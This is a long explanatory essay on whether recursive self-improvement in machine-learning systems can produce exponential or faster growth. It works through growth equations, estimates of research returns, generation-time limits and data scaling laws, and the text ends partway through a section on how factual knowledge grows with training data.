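# Can recursive self-improvement in machine-learning systems be exponential?

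## What recursive self-improvement means and what kinds of growth are at issue

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to produce a better system, which in turn is better at producing the next. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it has become a practical matter now that AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. As long as people do all the research, progress in AI depends on how many researchers there are and how well they work. Once AI systems do part of it, each advance also helps to make the next one. The result might be exponential growth, meaning growth by the same factor in every equal period, or something faster. It might also be a modest speedup that soon fades.

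In rough outline, one round of the loop begins when an AI system, usually working with human researchers, comes up with a change to how AI systems are made, such as a better training method or cleaner data. The company tries the change on small models and, if it works, uses it to train the next large model. The new model then takes over the old one's share of the research and finds better changes, or finds them sooner. The loop depends on that last step, which may not happen, because a model can get better at its ordinary tasks without getting better at AI research. In their survey *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) count improvement as recursive only when it reaches the mechanism that produces further improvements.

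Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much of the work the AI must do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term for full automation, with no human intervention. Its *Technical primer* uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI that is already under way. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term more broadly, including cases where people still do nearly everything and cases where the gains fizzle out. The wider sense is more useful for a question about growth rates, since the loop can speed up progress long before it runs without people.

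### From Good's argument to AI research by AI

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

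Good did not specify how large each improvement would be or how long each round would take, and his conclusion depends on both. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives a case in which machines keep improving without an explosion because each generation gains only half as much as the one before. If a machine adds half its starting intelligence in the first round, a quarter in the next and an eighth after that, it will never reach twice its starting level, however many rounds it completes. An explosion requires a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

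Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the version of recursive self-improvement that dominated debate in the 2000s. In this version, an AI reads its own program, finds the parts that are slow or badly designed and rewrites them, and the rewritten program repeats the process. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 description, in which recursion begins when somebody gives the AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Each round could be very quick, because rewriting software doesn't require a new chip factory.

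Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduces the arithmetic with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, as a simple starting example and not as evidence about AI. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average below 1, it would have died away. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the same average had come from immediately released neutrons alone, doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expected AI to be either well above or well below the threshold. According to the summary of his 2008 post in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, recursive self-improvement should either flatline or "FOOM" (suddenly run away), and steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely.

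Today, by contrast, improvement happens across a line of models, each of which helps a company make its successor. A current model does not contain a tidy program that it could read and correct. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes leading companies as already working this way. According to AISI, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The feedback can run through many channels. Ord lists chip design, chip manufacture, cheaper training, more effective training and changes to the software around a model.

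### How a current model is made

A current AI model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. The online explainer *Understanding AI* gives the example of a model with a trillion weights, 32 billion of which are used for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

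Most of the adjusting happens through prediction. Take a model that is learning to continue the words "The capital of France is". It assigns a probability to every token it knows; suppose "Paris" gets 20%. The training program converts this into an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, which here comes to 1.61. It then calculates, for every weight at once, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. That figure is the slope of the error, and each weight takes a small step downhill:

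new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

After some steps of this process, called gradient descent, "Paris" might get 25%, and the error is down to 1.39. In practice the program averages the slopes over large batches of text before each step and takes a great many steps.

Pre-training, the first and largest stage, applies this procedure to trillions of tokens of text and other data. Grammar, facts and some reasoning all help predict the next token, so the model learns a good deal of each. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center defines as further training on many examples of tasks with correct responses.

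Next is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring program grades the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards", where a computer can check the answer. Many tasks, including choosing a good research question, have no answer that a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance on them may plateau.

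A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it does not permanently learn from the work it does. An "agent" is this fixed model inside a scaffold (Liu and colleagues call it a harness), the program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An AI system that writes a better scaffold benefits at once, but if it invents a better training method, someone has to run the training before anyone benefits.

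### Shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. If the factor keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential and the doubling times shrink. An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, is AI progress that grows this way because AI is doing the research. Singular growth is so fast that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth, the example in the table below, is one kind of singular growth. S-shaped growth starts out much like an exponential and then levels off below a ceiling.

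| Period | Linear (+1) | Exponential (×2) | Faster than exponential (×2, ×3, ×4 ...) | Singular (infinite at period 5) | S-shaped (ceiling at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | infinite | 7.8 |

Early figures are a poor guide to the shape of a curve. The singular column in the table is the slowest for the first three periods and has only just caught up with the linear column at period 4. The S-shaped column is hard to tell from plain doubling in the first period. Rising growth rates do not show that a curve is singular either. Ord considers a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would still be finite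 at every date, as in the table's fourth column.

No position in this debate requires intelligence to become infinite. An equation that predicts infinite growth at a finite date may describe events well for a while and then fail before that date. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, points out that the Earth would not exist in its present form if any recursive process in its history had grown without limit, but this leaves open how high the limit is. Exponential growth that lasts for only ten doublings still multiplies the starting value by about a thousand.

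The shape of the growth curve is also separate from its speed. If AI made all AI research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress would take a year. Ord considers even that dangerous. Exponential growth also doesn't require recursive self-improvement. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades while people did the research, though the number of researchers and their funding kept growing. The disputed claim is that AI systems could sustain or exceed such growth through their own contributions to research.

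### Exponential on which scale?

Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, begins with two "mathematical quibbles", both of them important. One is that exponential growth is not a singularity. The function 2^t has a finite value and slope at every time t, while 1/(1 − t) has neither at t = 1. The singular column in the table uses this second function, stretched so that the break falls at period 5. Many people who predict a technological "singularity" argue only for exponential growth, so even good evidence for their view would not be evidence for a mathematical singularity.

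Walsh also points out that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. When a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same progress in intelligence can correctly be described as either, depending on which is used as the measure. Ord explains that chess has this ambiguity. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and chess programs have improved roughly linearly on that scale. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth.

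A singularity depends less on the choice of scale than an exponential does, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. But a singularity can still disappear on a scale that has a maximum. Suppose a system fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000. The number of tasks between failures could rise towards infinity while the success rate goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and finally to 100%. Ord sees a similar risk in the widely cited "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is measured by the evaluation organisation METR. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but a system that had it might still lack abilities that the test leaves out.

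The claim that AI is improving exponentially has no definite meaning until someone specifies which quantity is growing. Walsh assumes that some reasonable scale of intelligence exists. Much of the later modelling, including Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), focuses on AI software and the returns to research on it. Software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a given amount of computing yields, has natural units and fits into a growth equation, but more efficient AI is not necessarily more intelligent.

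### The sceptical case

Sceptics differ in how much they deny. Lambert, for example, accepts that self-improvement is real and rejects only a fast takeoff. The broadest case against exponential growth has four premises.

1. Each further training example teaches a model less than the one before. Returns are logarithmic: performance rises by a fixed amount each time the number of examples is multiplied by a fixed factor. If going from one million examples to ten million buys one step of improvement, the next step takes another ninety million.

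2. Models improve only through gradient training. A model cannot open up its own weights and rewrite them into something cleverer. Even a model that designed a better architecture would have to wait while a successor trained from scratch, and for the LessWrong post *FOOM seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm* this puts an upper limit on the speed of the loop.

3. Human intelligence owes its growth to culture more than to better brains. People can do vastly more than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago with much the same brains, because language, writing and institutions let knowledge pile up. A cleverer individual mind, on this view, was never the engine of progress.

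4. The space of possible improvements is too large to search quickly. A design with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million variants, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Researchers find the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky sets out this position, without endorsing it, under the name "intelligence fizzle": if work w brings a return of only log(w), reinvesting the return achieves almost nothing. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 3, and 1,003 units yield 3.0013.

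If all four hold, more examples bring ever smaller gains, a model cannot avoid this by rewriting itself, the search for a better way of learning is too slow to compensate, and human history offers no precedent for growth through better minds alone. The sceptic concludes that AI systems working on AI cannot sustain exponential growth, let alone anything faster. A sceptic can still expect AI to reach human ability. Walsh, writing in 2016, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that runaway self-improvement would produce it or take it further.

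## How feedback and diminishing returns combine into a growth rate

When AI systems do AI research, better software lets the same computers do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers find the easier ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Growth speeds up if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary computers that have room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of researchers doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples.

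If the cost rose by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the doublings would take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Each doubling takes the same time only if its cost exactly doubles whenever the workforce does.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this kind of progress in 1995, with technology in general in mind. Applied to AI software, it is:

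dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is the software's efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. Below 1, they make less than twice as much because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas get to find as the software improves. At β = 0, a month of research by the same team improves the software by the same percentage each time. At β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount each time, so the percentage gain shrinks.

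Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same, and the growth rate falls if β is above zero. At β = 1, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles.

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers those chips can run is proportional to A, so A takes the place of R in the equation (c absorbs the constant of proportionality):

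growth rate of A = c · A^λ · A^(−β) = c · A^(λ−β)

Whether the growth rate rises or falls as the software improves depends on how λ compares with β, usually expressed as the returns parameter r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

r is useful because economists can estimate it from past data, before AI does all the research. It is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When λ = 1, the equation's solution has A^β rising in proportion to cumulative research effort. Doubling that effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings, so r = 1/β. When λ is below 1, r still has this meaning as long as research effort has been growing exponentially.

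Ord points out that this kind of equation describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and presumably would when that was more effective.

### Worked doubling times

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of the software takes 12 months. After each doubling of A, the next one requires 2^β times as much research, and there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. If β = 2/3, each doubling requires 1.59 times as much research as the last and takes 79% as long, while if β = 1.43, it requires 2.69 times as much and takes 35% longer.

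| Doubling | β = 2/3 (r = 1.5) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.43 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.5 | 12 | 16 |
| 3rd | 7.6 | 12 | 22 |
| 4th | 6.0 | 12 | 29 |
| 5th | 4.8 | 12 | 40 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 40 months | 60 months | 119 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, but diminishing returns rule out acceleration only if they are steep enough to outweigh the growing workforce. At r = 1.5, the infinite series of doubling times adds up to 58 months, at which point the equation reaches infinity.

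A loop with r below 1 can still be fast for a while, because r determines how the doubling time changes, not where it starts. Eth and Davidson consider a first doubling of one month with r = 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. If r were 3, those four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Exponential growth as the borderline case

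λ describes how well researchers divide up their work, and β describes how quickly good ideas run out. Steady exponential growth requires the two to be equal. Nothing in the equation makes them equal, so economists call this a knife-edge case.

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to either flatline or run away, for a similar reason. He argued that anything in between would need an exactly right law of diminishing returns to "fly through the soft takeoff keyhole" (quoted on the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*). He found steady progress much more plausible when whatever does the improving stays roughly the same, as when evolution improved brains or human brains improved technology. In the equation, this is the case where R does not depend on A.

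In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to develop better algorithms or obtain more and faster computers. He called this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He described an "intelligence combustion", with returns just above break-even, as a case between a fizzle and an explosion. The argument for combustion is that the world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, it has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and machines that take over some of the work need not change that.

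He argued for the explosion by pointing out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the search for better brains did not run into steeply falling returns. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also proposed that every camp write down its curve of returns, so that the historical record could rule some out. Later growth models carry out part of this proposal.

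His nuclear pile grows exponentially at any constant multiplication factor above 1, so it is not an example of the keyhole. Each neutron leads to the same number of new ones regardless of how many there already are, which corresponds to λ = β = 1. No known law makes this true of AI researchers.

Growth can stay close to exponential over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, even if r is not exactly 1. With λ = 1, the doubling time falls by about half over that span if r = 1.1 and roughly doubles if r = 0.9. Measurements are noisy enough that either case could look exponential for years.

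Exponential growth needs no coincidence if research inputs from outside the loop grow exponentially. Suppose the research input R in the growth rate c · R^λ · A^(−β) is a human workforce that grows exponentially. The growth rate of the software rises when R^λ grows faster than A^β, and falls when ideas get harder to find more quickly than the growing workforce can offset. For any β above zero, it settles where R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, with A growing at r times the rate of R. With r = 0.7 and a workforce that doubles every year, the software doubles every 17 months. Jones explained steady technological growth in much this way, arguing that ideas get harder to find but the number of people looking for them keeps growing.

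The same balance can arise when AI does the research and the stock of chips grows. Research effort is then proportional to the number of chips times A. If r is below 1, software growth settles at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of the chip stock. With r = 0.7 and a chip stock that doubles every year, the software doubles about every five months, compared with 17 months if only the chip stock drove research effort. A feedback loop too weak to accelerate growth on its own could still make exponential growth more than three times as fast while the chip stock kept growing.

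Eth and Davidson also mention that politics could hold growth near the borderline, even though nothing in the technology does. People might put up barriers when AI progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

### What logarithmic returns do to the equation

The sceptical case begins with logarithmic returns, which arise partly because most new training examples repeat what a model has already learned. To put this into the equation, let D be the effective training input, meaning the number of examples adjusted for how much the training method gets out of each. Better methods raise D just as more data does. Let C be the model's score:

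C = k · ln D

If k is 0.434, for instance, the score rises by one point for every tenfold increase in D. The input itself grows through research:

d ln D/dt = c · P · D^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of D, and P is research productivity, or how much the AI researchers get done in a month. This is the earlier growth equation with D in place of A and P in place of R^λ. Future growth depends on how productivity responds to the score.

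Suppose that every additional point multiplies research productivity by the same factor, so that P = e^(mC). Since C is k · ln D, P equals D^(km), and the growth rate becomes:

d ln D/dt = c · D^(km−β)

Growth accelerates if km exceeds β. Researchers' productivity rises exponentially with the score, and the score rises logarithmically with D, so productivity rises as a power of D. If each tenfold increase in D again adds one point to the score, and β = 2/3, ideas become 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times harder to find with each point. Growth then speeds up if a point makes researchers five times as productive, and slows down if it makes them four times as productive. When growth speeds up, the score also rises faster and faster, even though each point takes ten times as much input as the one before.

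If productivity is instead proportional to the score, so that a model with twice the score does twice the research, the growth rate of C is c · D^(−β), where c absorbs the constants. If β is above zero, that rate falls towards zero as D grows, and progress slows. If β is zero, the rate is constant, so the score grows exponentially and D grows as the exponential of an exponential.

Ord studies this last case using the equation dA/dt = A · log A. The equation would apply, for example, if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Growth is then faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time, a combination the usual power-law equation cannot produce. Ord thinks this equation is plausible but notes that it would no longer hold if ideas became even slightly harder to find.

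Logarithmic returns alone therefore don't settle the question, because they determine only how much input each additional point requires. A sceptic also has to show that a point raises research productivity too little to supply the input for the next one. The "fizzle" argument omits this step and simply adds the return, log(w), to the original amount of work. If the return is instead a higher score that makes the whole workforce several times as productive, the total is very different.

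In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds the same kind of threshold on a logarithmic scale of capability, which measures how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. The model uses the ratio of how much an additional unit of capability raises research productivity to how much harder it makes further progress. When this ratio is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In the basic version of the model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop can also pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. If laboratories learn from each other, the field as a whole can pass the threshold while every laboratory is still below it.

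### A first test of the condition

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give numerical values for a condition of this form. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The index is an empirical example of logarithmic returns because it has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation across many orders of magnitude. They put k at roughly 6.5, or 15 points for every tenfold increase in computation, and assume that better algorithms count for as much as more computation. They also assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1.

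On these figures, growth accelerates by itself if one more index point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Since then, models have gained 16 points and Anthropic's engineers have reported getting about four times as much done, which works out to 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own estimates and engineering is only one part of research.

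This is some evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but it averages over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point keeps increasing, it could pass 15% with no change in the other quantities. In a later note for METR, two of the researchers described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

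Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and expect them because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than at others. It may help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster.

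The analysis also includes economic feedback. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for chips and data, which improve the next models. This would happen even if AI did no research. The combined condition adds the strengths of all the loops, so several loops that are each too weak alone could pass the threshold together, though the economic ones take longer to complete a cycle.

### Estimates of r

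If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson's roughest estimate covers computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which they advise treating with great caution.

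They give more weight to an analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a later estimate for language models and a new one for the efficiency of running a trained model, which more directly affects how many AI researchers a company can run.

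| What became more efficient | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Use of data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Tadepalli |
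| Running a trained model | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Better prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, might double it again. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed, because all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing. Researchers may have needed that growth to discover and test their ideas. Each increase in computing power also let them make easy improvements that only work at the new scale, which they couldn't do with fixed hardware.

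The data behind all this are weak. Effort is usually measured by headcount, which counts a trainee the same as a leading scientist and ignores the experiments they run. Cunningham and colleagues say there are no public figures on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for their own research. Tadepalli's ratio for running a trained model divides a growth rate mainly from 2024 and 2025 by the growth in company staff since late 2022.

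Estimates of efficiency growth are no more certain. In the sources that Tadepalli combines, they range from about 9% a year to a 3.2-fold improvement a year. Dividing these by the same growth in staff would give an r of about 0.1 or 1.4. The low estimate includes only training improvements that help equally at every scale. By the same source's estimate, most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. If so, a good part of past software progress depended on growth in hardware, and r on a fixed stock of chips could be well below the figures in the table.

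Judging by the historical evidence, r is probably not far below 1 or far above 4. That range includes values at which the loop fades and values at which it explodes, and the evidence is least informative near the threshold between them, where a small difference in r changes the outcome.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The basic equation treats a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

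Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks, all necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r. Both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware, and the lower one determines the rate of progress in the long run.

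Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. The estimate for capability is less direct because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, Tadepalli infers that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

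In simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range, both conditions held 49% of the time, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The finding that efficiency is a likelier bottleneck than capability is useful, but it depends on the capability figure, which extrapolates from 96 tasks in one test to all of AI research. If the work that remains for people is deciding what to study, rather than doing longer versions of the same tasks, capability could be the tighter limit. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

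Tadepalli's result, which looks more favourable to acceleration than the 9% of Cunningham and colleagues, addresses a different question. The 9% is the contribution that better models made to research while people still did much of it. Tadepalli asks what would happen in the long run if the automated share kept rising at its recent pace.

### Generation time and the possibility of infinite growth

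Whenever r is above 1, the basic equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous, as if each gain in the software immediately contributed to the next. Real loops run in rounds, and a gain contributes nothing to the next improvement until its round is complete. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round takes at least three months, at most 20 rounds fit into five years. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after 20 rounds. In the worked example with r = 1.5, the continuous equation reached infinity after 58 months, when only 19 three-month rounds would be complete. Growth could still be faster than exponential, with each round multiplying A by more than the last, but A would not reach infinity in a finite time.

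To reach infinity by a finite date, the loop must complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, halving each time, add up to 24 months. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, where the nth takes 12/n months, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. By Ord's theorem, growth is singular exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to infinity.

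The condition on improvements is easy to meet, since adding one unit to A in every round is enough, and so is adding 1/n units in the nth round. But if the length of the rounds shrinks only as 1/n, no improvement is large enough to make growth singular, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. Rising growth rates therefore do not prove singular growth, because if rounds have a fixed length but achieve more and more, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

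The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. In it, AI systems take over the development of faster chips and run on the chips they develop. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the systems then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Real chip development also takes factories, money and growing research effort, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any such loop could bring its generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains from redesigning it alone would soon run out.

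A minimum generation time makes exponential growth a serious possibility again. Suppose that every round improves the software by 10%. If automation shortens the rounds from a year to a month, the software goes from improving 10% a year to roughly tripling every year. While the rounds are getting shorter, the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential at the new, higher rate, then eventually levels off as the software nears some ceiling. Ord finds this sequence plausible, though the exponential stretch depends on each round continuing to bring the same percentage gain.

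Burtsev's model has a similar speed limit. If each improvement leads to one twice as large in the next development cycle, the effect can double at most once per cycle. A company can raise this limit only by shortening the cycle, however many researchers and chips it adds.

Generation times are therefore worth measuring separately, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them. Growth figures over a few months or years can't replace them. Finding r above 1 over such a period is some evidence of an explosion, but whether growth becomes singular depends on how returns and generation times change over the whole process, including its future.

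## What a model gains from each further training example

Sceptics often state their first premise as the claim that neural networks need exponentially more data for linear gains. If each equal gain takes ten times as much data, a company that already trains on a tenth of all useful text can make only one more such gain from the rest. How serious this limit is depends on what "gains" means, because prediction error, the share of questions a model can answer and the number of facts it knows respond differently to more data.

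### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and then a larger one called Chinchilla. It has the form:

loss = floor + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their results. The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the last is the error from having too little data. Because the terms are added, a bigger model cannot remove the error from scarce data.

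The original study put b at about 0.28, and the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives that value. At that value, halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much data. Halving it again takes about 140 times the original amount.

That figure is probably too pessimistic. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from a published chart, refitted the equation and found that b was 0.37. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its own fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected value, each halving takes about 6.7 times as much data.

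For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected equation gives a loss of about 1.97. The floor accounts for 1.82 of this, and the model-size and data terms for about 0.08 each. Halving the data term would take 9 trillion tokens, and halving it again would take 62 trillion. Unlimited text would lower the loss only to 1.90 unless the model also grew.

Small changes in average error can still matter, because most tokens are easy and the average doesn't show what happens on the hard ones. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined the errors of a family of language models on about 10 million tokens. Errors close to zero were by far the most common, and a minority of difficult tokens accounted for nearly all of the average.

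The data term follows a power law, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor removes a fixed share of what remains of the term. With b at 0.28, the first tenfold increase removes 48% of the original data term, the next removes 25% of it, and the one after that 13%. Logarithmic returns would instead add the same number of points with each tenfold increase, until the score reached its maximum. The phrase "exponentially more data for linear gains" strictly describes logarithmic returns, which prediction error does not follow. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over a short range, because D^(−b) is close to 1 − b · ln D when b · ln D is small.

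### Why knowledge can show logarithmic returns

A model's knowledge of facts can grow logarithmically with the number of training examples, for a reason that has little to do with neural networks. Suppose there are a billion facts and each fact's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the second most common fact appears half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth appears a hundredth as often. Words in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. Suppose also that each training example states one fact, drawn at random according to these frequencies, and that a model learns a fact after seeing it once.

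The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... up to a billion terms is about 21.3, so the fact at rank k makes up 1/(21.3 · k) of all examples. After n examples, the model has seen that fact n/(21.3 · k) times on average. It therefore knows most facts up to a rank of roughly n/21.3, and a shrinking share of the rarer ones. If a test asks about each fact as often as it appears in the data, the share of questions the model can answer is close to:

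coverage = (ln n + constant) / 21.3

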